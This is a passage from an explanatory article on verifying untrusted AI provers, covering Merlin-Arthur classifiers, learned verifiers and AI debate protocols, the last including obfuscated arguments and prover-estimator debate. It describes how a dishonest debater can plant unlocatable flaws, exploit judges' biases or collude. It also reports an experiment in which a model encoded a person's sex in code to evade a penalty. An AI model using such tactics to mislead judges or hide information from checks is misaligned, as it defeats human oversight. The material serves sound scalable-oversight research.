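In one test, the researchers used census records to train a classifier to accept only men, and penalised Merlin for revealing a person's sex. They first removed marital status and family relationship from the records, because these features themselves reveal sex and Morgana can't stop Merlin from using them. When Arthur's training ignored soundness, Merlin signalled sex in code, showing education for men and working hours for women. When the training included soundness, Merlin showed sex openly despite the same penalty. A larger penalty made Merlin hide it again, but accuracy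 fell to 45%.

They also compared the bound with direct estimates of precision on two pairs of handwritten digits. The estimates were always above the bound, which supports the assumptions for those images but doesn't show whether they hold for larger images.

### Guarantees about most problems, or about a whole model

A learned verifier can also be sound against every argument on most problems. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) calls a verifier "trustable" if, on most problems from a given distribution, it accepts no false chain of reasoning, though it may reject some correct ones. On those problems, a prover gains nothing by searching harder for a deceptive argument, but an attacker who can choose the problem may still find one where the verifier accepts a false chain.

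Another approach is to check the learned model itself instead of its answers. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification, introduced by Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff in 2021, an untrusted learner helps a verifier find a prediction rule that is nearly as accurate as the best one in some class. The verifier can estimate a rule's error from random labelled examples, but it can't easily tell whether the class contains a much better rule, so the learner has to prove that it doesn't. An honest learner must be able to succeed, and no learner, however powerful, may get a much worse rule accepted, except with small probability. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) gives a protocol for rules that depend on only $k$ of $n$ yes-or-no attributes, when all inputs are equally likely. The number of examples the verifier needs is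 proportional to $2^k$ and doesn't depend on $n$. The paper's efficient protocols cover simple classes of this kind, which are much simpler than a language model, and the guarantee covers a rule's average error, not any single prediction.

### Which tasks qualify

A hand-written verifier needs an exact definition of a correct answer and proofs that a real prover can feasibly produce. The other methods require less but give weaker guarantees.

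| Task | Method | What has no guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a greatest common divisor | Hand-written verifier | Whether the model can prove a given answer |
| Proving a theorem in Lean | Hand-written verifier | Whether the formal statement matches the intended claim |
| Writing code to a formal specification | Hand-written verifier | Whether the specification captures what the user wants |
| Telling boats from islands in photos | Merlin-Arthur classifier | The verdict on any one photo |
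| Finding the few attributes that best predict a label | PAC verification | Any single prediction |
| Judging whether a summary is fair | None | The verdict |

The last task meets none of the requirements. Nobody has an exact definition of a fair summary, and people may disagree about the labels. Small features don't help much, because a summary can mislead by leaving something out, and no part of it shows what is missing. Designers can still separate out the parts of the task that have exact answers. For example, a short program can check that every quotation in the summary occurs in the source, while a person or a trained verifier judges whether the summary is fair.

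## How does the one-prover game relate to AI debate?

No short program can tell whether a summary leaves out something important, but a rival who has read the source could point to the missing passage. AI debate relies on such rivals. Two provers argue against each other until they reach a narrow dispute, and the judge only has to settle that dispute.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train models whose answers are too complicated for people to check directly. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A person then decides which model won, and the game is zero-sum. In one example, the judge asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only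 two weeks.

This debate leaves out most of what there is to know about Alaska and Bali. The two opponents choose one line of argument and follow it to a statement that the judge can assess. The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues regard that as an empirical question for any given judge and subject.

### Playing out a formula

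Debate handles PSPACE problems much more simply than the sumcheck protocol does. For example, Alice might defend the claim "there is an $x$ such that, for every $y$, $x$ is true or $y$ is false". She chooses $x$, then Bob, who attacks the claim, chooses $y$. The judge checks whether the condition holds for those values. Alice can win by choosing "true" for $x$, whatever Bob chooses.

Now change the condition to "exactly one of $x$ and $y$ is true". This claim is false, and Bob wins by copying Alice's choice.

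Alice chooses the value for each "there is", because she needs only one that works, and Bob chooses the value for each "for every", because he needs only one counterexample. A claim with 100 alternating quantifiers takes 100 moves, and the judge evaluates the condition only once, although the variables have $2^{100}$ possible combinations of values. Because every problem in PSPACE translates into claims of this form in polynomial time, Irving and colleagues conclude that debate between perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE with a polynomial-time judge. If Alice makes one statement and Bob makes none, the game can settle only problems in NP.

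This judge uses no randomness and makes no mistakes. With a single prover, such a verifier can check only problems in NP, so in debate the opponent takes the place of the random challenges in an interactive proof.

The judge doesn't need to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, for every problem in PSPACE, a judge can decide a question about an $n$-bit input by inspecting a number of transcript bits that grows only in proportion to $\log n$. This is plausible because a debater can identify one step in a million with 20 bits.

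The idea of competing provers is older than AI debate. Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer studied it in other terms in 1981, four years before interactive proofs appeared. In 1997, Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian showed that two competing provers can settle PSPACE problems in fewer rounds than a standard interactive proof needs (recounted in Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*).

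### Who finds the lie

Irving and colleagues use the counting of primes to show how a debate locates a false statement. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose Alice claims 26. She must say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to 26, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half whose figure is wrong, Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they reach a single number. The table shows one such debate.

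| Range that Bob picks | Primes that Alice claims | Actual primes |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 (the opening claim) | 26 | 25 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 1 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 |
| 91 | 1 | 0 |

The judge adds a few small numbers and then checks that 91 is 7 × 13.

Without Bob, the judge could only pick halves at random. The chance of reaching 91 in six choices would be 1 in 64, and Alice's figures would be true everywhere else. For a range of $2^{100}$ numbers, the chance would be 1 in $2^{100}$. The sumcheck protocol avoids this problem by using polynomials that spread an error to nearly every point, so a random challenge will almost always reveal it. A debate leaves the error in one place and relies on the opponent to find it.

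Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition of debate makes the dependence explicit. Let $A$ argue for yes and $B$ for no. With constants $c > 1/2 > s$, a debate protocol has to satisfy two conditions:

- Completeness: if the answer is yes, the honest $A$ gets the verifier to accept with probability at least $c$, whatever $B$ does.
- Soundness: if the answer is no, the honest $B$ keeps the probability of acceptance to at most $s$, whatever $A$ does.

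In a one-prover system, only completeness assumes an honest prover. Soundness holds against every prover and depends only on the verifier. In a debate, soundness also needs an honest opponent who can find the flaw and show it to the judge. If Bob picks the range 1–50 in the prime debate, where Alice's figure is right, she can tell the truth from then on and the judge accepts her wrong answer of 26. The same happens if Bob deliberately helps her.

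Irving and colleagues note that if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to lie in ways that he can't refute. They propose giving both debaters the same weights so that neither is stronger. They also warn against weakening the game's opposed rewards, which are meant to prevent collusion. If both models earned a reward for seeming honest, they could agree on statements that sound consistent but are false.

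In return for this dependence, debate makes a "no" verdict as informative as a "yes", provided that both debaters are competent, because its definition treats the two answers alike. With one prover, a claim may be rejected only because the prover argued it badly.

Debate also works for questions that involve human judgement. The sumcheck verifier needs a formula for the problem, but nobody has one for whether a clause in a contract is fair. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat human judgement as a black box that answers questions, and point out that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that consult such a box. Fortnow and Sipser had earlier proved a result of this kind, about an imaginary source of answers. Debate still works because the opponent can lead the judge to a single question to ask the box.

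| | One prover | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to examine | The verifier, usually at random | The opposing debater |
| What the judge must be able to check | The prover's answers to its questions | The one statement still in dispute |
| What defeats a false claim | The verifier's rule | The judge's rule and a capable opponent |
| What a rejection shows | Little, since the prover may have argued badly | That the answer is no, if the debater arguing for yes was capable |

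### What an equilibrium promises

In the formula game, Alice wins at every Nash equilibrium if the claim is true, and Bob wins at every one if it is false. When the claim is true, Alice has a strategy that beats every reply. If she sometimes lost, she would gain by switching to it, so the players would not be at an equilibrium. The same argument applies to Bob when the claim is false.

In a debate, the judge already follows a fixed rule, so a debater with a winning strategy can use it immediately. Debate therefore avoids the coordination problem of the prover-verifier game, where neither player can adopt a protocol alone.

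The fixed rule is also the main limit on this result. At equilibrium, the prover-verifier game is supposed to produce a sound verifier, whereas debate depends on a judge who already evaluates the final statement correctly. If people reliably misjudge some kind of statement, a dishonest debater gains by steering every debate toward statements of that kind. Irving and colleagues worry in particular about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion.

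Debate is meant to work without labelled answers, whereas a prover-verifier game needs them to train its verifier. When Irving and colleagues tested debate, they trained the judge beforehand and kept it fixed. They explain that training the judge together with the debaters would assume knowledge of the truth, "which is exactly what we hope to do without".

The two methods also differ after training. In the one-prover game, a sound verifier checks each new answer. Irving and colleagues would stop holding debates once training ends and use the model's opening answer, so the user would rely on the habits the model learned.

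### One adviser at a time

Anil and colleagues briefly compare their game with debate in their 2021 paper. Their game has only one debater, the prover, and they also see a difference in purpose. In their reading, Irving and colleagues expected an adversary to make the system robust, whereas Anil and colleagues wanted the game to discover proof protocols, which are rules for what counts as a convincing argument. They believe this aim is closer to the spirit of later work on debate by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, which tried to find out which forms of argument most reliably lead people to true conclusions.

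Although Kirchner and colleagues' game has a helpful prover and a sneaky one, it is less like a debate than like what researchers call consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. The verifier reads one solution at a time, without knowing who wrote it, and neither prover replies to the other. To catch the sneaky solution that gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25, the verifier has to find the faulty line by itself. In a debate, an opponent would point out the error, and the judge would only need to check that division.

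The rewards differ too. In Irving and colleagues' debate, both models may choose the same answer and, unlike the sneaky prover, neither is rewarded for being wrong.

Consultancy with an untrained judge is a weak safeguard, because a persuasive adviser is just as persuasive when the answer is wrong. Kirchner and colleagues' verifier has an advantage over such a judge because it was trained on many labelled examples of deception. Experiments in which consultancy does worse than debate therefore don't show that a trained verifier would also do worse than debate.

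### Flaws that nobody can locate

Some of the gaps in neural training affect debate and the prover-verifier game equally. Irving and colleagues know of no theory that explains why two models training against each other should settle at an equilibrium. They describe a cycle in which both models learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, after which a model that starts lying again can win. They also concede that their hope for honest behaviour near, rather than exactly at, an equilibrium is "far from a solid argument".

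A more serious problem is that the PSPACE result assumes perfect players. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects that no computer, however "superhuman", is likely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones, and proposes centring the theory on learning. When debaters have limited computing power, they can easily tell lies that are practically impossible to locate.

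Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated argument problem in *Debate update* and illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is composite, but no known practical method comes close to factoring it. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. If it were composite, it would have a factor below its square root, so she splits the numbers up to the square root into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these ten claims is false, but he can't tell which one without finding the factor. If he guesses, he is wrong nine times out of ten, and Alice then splits the chosen range into ten more.

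After about 308 splits, the debate reaches a single number, and the chance that Bob has found the factor is about 1 in $10^{308}$. In nearly every debate, the judge checks that number, finds that it doesn't divide RSA-2048, and sees no fault in Alice's argument. Neither Alice nor Bob knows where the flaw is, but Alice doesn't need to know in order to win.

Bob could offer his own proof that the quick test works. Alice can reply that this proof also contains a mistake, though she can't say where. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument whose steps all pass inspection, and an opponent who insists that it contains an error. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate. Bob could probably persuade the judge that a flaw in the proof of the test would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048.

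The researchers found the ordinary cases harder to dismiss. In 2020 they had people debate physics problems, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. For every question they studied, it seemed possible to construct a dishonest argument that looked like an honest one. The debater starts from a false answer and keeps adding substantial claims, each with about an even chance of being true, until together they support the answer. With enough claims, some will be false, but nobody knows which ones.

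Honest arguments weren't noticeably shorter or simpler than dishonest ones. Two honest arguments had around 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. If an argument has 100 independent steps, each 99% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is only 37%.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that debaters who run in polynomial time can establish only claims in MA, far short of PSPACE. In MA, the prover sends just one message. These debaters can still use arguments short enough to check in full, and robust arguments, where the conclusion fails only if the argument contains many flaws and a random check therefore has a fair chance of finding one.

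A sound one-prover verifier fails differently on such questions. It rejects any claim it can't check, so a prover can't win with an obfuscated argument, but it also rejects true claims for which the prover has no checkable proof.

### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by making Alice commit to every step. Both debaters receive the same instructions, such as a plan for reviewing scientific studies, and some of the steps call for human judgement. Alice carries out the instructions and writes down the result of every step. Bob does the same, compares the two records, and points to the first step Alice got wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

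Alice's trick with RSA-2048 fails here, because she would have to write out checks of about $10^{308}$ possible factors. Bob also knows what each step should have produced, so he never has to search for a flaw in an unfamiliar argument.

Theorem 5.3 covers any problem a computer can solve in time $T$ with the help of yes-or-no human judgements. The honest debaters need time proportional to $T \log T$. If each question to a person is $l$ symbols long, the verifier needs time proportional to $l \log T$ and asks a fixed number of questions, however large $T$ is. The soundness error is zero, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. The theorem allows the verifier to read only selected parts of the record and to question separate copies of each debater that can't communicate.

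A related theorem covers solutions that Alice proposes herself, as long as a person could in principle have verified her full written argument. Training uses self-play. The equilibrium argument for the formula game also applies, because an honest debater always has a winning strategy.

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so another version treats each judgement as a probability. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, Alice is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning. She excludes one study and estimates that 75% of people would call its method flawed. If Bob objects, the verifier asks a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who call the method flawed is close enough to 75%.

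Alice could still cheat slightly at every step. Suppose a plan works only if 1,000 separate things go right, and each has a 0.1% chance of going wrong. If Alice reports every risk as zero, no single figure is noticeably off, but the plan fails 63% of the time. Theorem 6.2 therefore assumes the outcome isn't too sensitive to small errors. If every judgement's probability shifts by at most $\delta$, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than $K\delta$. The number of judgements needed grows with $K^2$, so the method saves work only if $K$ is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps.

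The number of human judgements doesn't depend on the length of the task, but it can be very large. With $K = 1$, the printed protocol compares Alice's figure with the true one to within 1/600, and the formula gives a sample of about 20 million judgements (assuming a natural logarithm). The constants make the proof work, and a tighter analysis could probably lower them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' own Lean version of the proof uses different constants. But under any analysis, estimating an evenly split opinion to within 1/600 takes hundreds of thousands of judgements.

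The debaters must also be able to predict human judgements very accurately, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede may be too strong a requirement. They leave open what happens when people are wrong about some questions. The full argument also has to be short enough to write out. If a model reaches a correct conclusion by a shortcut that has no written justification of manageable length, this protocol can't confirm it.

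### Putting probabilities on the claims

The prover-estimator protocol returns to splitting arguments into parts, but changes Bob's role. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into a few subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns each a probability. Alice then chooses one subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She gains only if she gets the direction right.

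In the RSA-2048 example, Bob says each of the ten ranges has a 90% chance of containing no factor, and exactly one of them contains one. Suppose the judge could check the range Alice picks, and Alice says Bob's 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the range has no factor and she gains 0.1. One time in ten it has one and she loses 0.9, so her average gain is zero. She can come out ahead on average only if she knows something about where the factor is, so she now has to locate the flaw instead of Bob.

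An honest Alice needs protection against an estimator, Bob, who doubts everything. If Bob gives a true claim a low probability, he can either keep giving low probabilities to its parts until the judge contradicts him at the end, or change his mind along the way and become inconsistent with his earlier estimate. Alice is rewarded for predicting the direction of either error. The stakes rise by a factor of $\rho$ each round, so catching Bob late makes up for her earlier losses.

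The number $\rho$ measures how fragile the argument is. An argument is $\rho$-stable if errors of at most $\epsilon$ in the probability of each subclaim change the conclusion with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. Suppose a conclusion needs all nine of its subclaims to be true, and they are. Bob can claim that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. His probability for each subclaim is off by only 1/9, but together his claims imply that the conclusion is certainly false, so $\rho$ is 9. Suppose instead that the conclusion is that most of nine studies support a drug, and six do. Bob has to claim that two of those six don't, which makes his probability for each of the six off by 1/3 if he treats them as equally likely to be wrong, so $\rho$ is 3.

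*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* contains two main theorems about a debate with $d$ levels of splitting. In Theorem 6.1, an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim in a stable argument gets an average payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on nearly every question, whatever Bob does. For any Alice, honest or not, there is a Bob who limits her average payoff to

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

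where $\eta$ is an error that Bob can shrink by using more computation. Theorem 6.2 draws the consequence for training. In every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as leader, she answers correctly with probability above $1 - 5\epsilon$, provided that exceptions to the assumptions are rare enough.

How rare the exceptions must be depends on $\rho$ and $d$. With $\rho = 3$ and five levels, $\rho^{d+1}$ is 729. To guarantee that Alice is right 95% of the time, the theorem needs two assumptions to each hold on all but about 1 in 73,000 questions: that there is a stable argument, and that a possible Alice can answer all its subclaims. The theorem gives a capable model a reason to report what it knows, but a model that lacks the capability can still be unreliable.

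Stability also determines how many debates training needs. If one of nine subclaims is flawed at each of five levels, random questioning finds the flaw about once in 59,000 debates. With $\rho = 3$, training gets a useful signal on the order of once every 243 debates. When every subclaim must hold, $\rho$ equals the number of subclaims and this advantage disappears. Every step of a mathematical proof must hold, so the paper suggests checking the steps in Lean and reserving debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

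An honest Alice whose only argument is fragile will lose, because the protocol can't distinguish her from a dishonest one. This keeps out false claims but also some true ones, as sound one-prover systems do. It also means that both responses to obfuscation exclude much the same arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' limit on $K$ and the limit on $\rho$ each rule out long arguments in which every step must be correct, which Barnes and Christiano had already identified as the difficult case.

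Soundness is much weaker here than in an interactive proof. It holds only on average over questions, and the estimator is tailored to one particular Alice. The bound on Bob's size grows with $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, a factor of about 134 million when $q$ is 9. The proof shows that a good Bob exists by running a learning procedure that nobody could run in practice, because it consults the true answers at every step. If training produces a worse Bob, which it might, Alice's payoff is no evidence of her honesty, although the paper proposes using that payoff to tell whether training has succeeded.

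The main theorem in the paper's first version, from 2025, contained an error in the definition of stability. Three of the paper's authors found the error and corrected it in the July 2026 version. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) credits the prover-estimator protocol with progress on obfuscated arguments and proposes a new protocol that it calls instance-optimal, which usually means close to the best possible on each individual problem.

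### Debates in practice

Irving and colleagues tested their proposal on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small network that saw only four or six pixels of each image. An honest player argued for the correct digit and a liar for another, and they took turns revealing pixels. The players couldn't lie about a pixel's colour, but each could choose the pixels that helped its case. The table shows how often the judge reached the correct answer, averaged over which player went first.

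| | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels, no debate | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate, liar free to change its answer | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Debate, liar committed to one answer | 85.2% | 88.9% |

The last row is a demanding test because the liar played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and only had to win one. The gap between the last two rows shows how much it helps to make the liar commit to one answer.

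With six pixels revealed, the liar still won on about one image in nine, and its wins were concentrated on a few digits. It could often pass off a 5 as an 8, probably because players could reveal only the bright pixels that make up the digit. The honest player knew the answer, but to refute an 8 it would have had to reveal a dark spot where an 8 has a stroke, which the rules didn't allow.

Experiments with language models followed in 2023 and 2024. Akbir Khan and colleagues put their main finding in the title of their paper, *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers*. Hammond and Adam-Day summarise two other studies from 2024 that compared debate with consultancy. In one, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that judges did better with debate than with a single consultant, on a range of tasks that went beyond question answering, but only slightly better than judges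 working alone. Kenton and colleagues suspected that this limited improvement was partly because they had not trained their models to debate.

Samuel Arnesen and colleagues did train the debaters, but only on question answering. The judge's accuracy rose when they trained models to win debates, but not when they trained a model to persuade as a lone consultant. We would expect this if having an opponent makes persuasion safer. The trained debaters also quoted more evidence from the text.

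These studies measure how often a judge is right on average, with debaters that training or instructions happened to produce. None of them shows how well a judge would do against a model that had learned to build obfuscated arguments. Hammond and Adam-Day's own comparison doesn't settle whether one prover or two is better. Debate didn't help with graphs, and its ranking on code changed with a detail of the training data. The corrected July 2026 version of the prover-estimator paper still lists turning its protocol into a training experiment with language models as an open problem.
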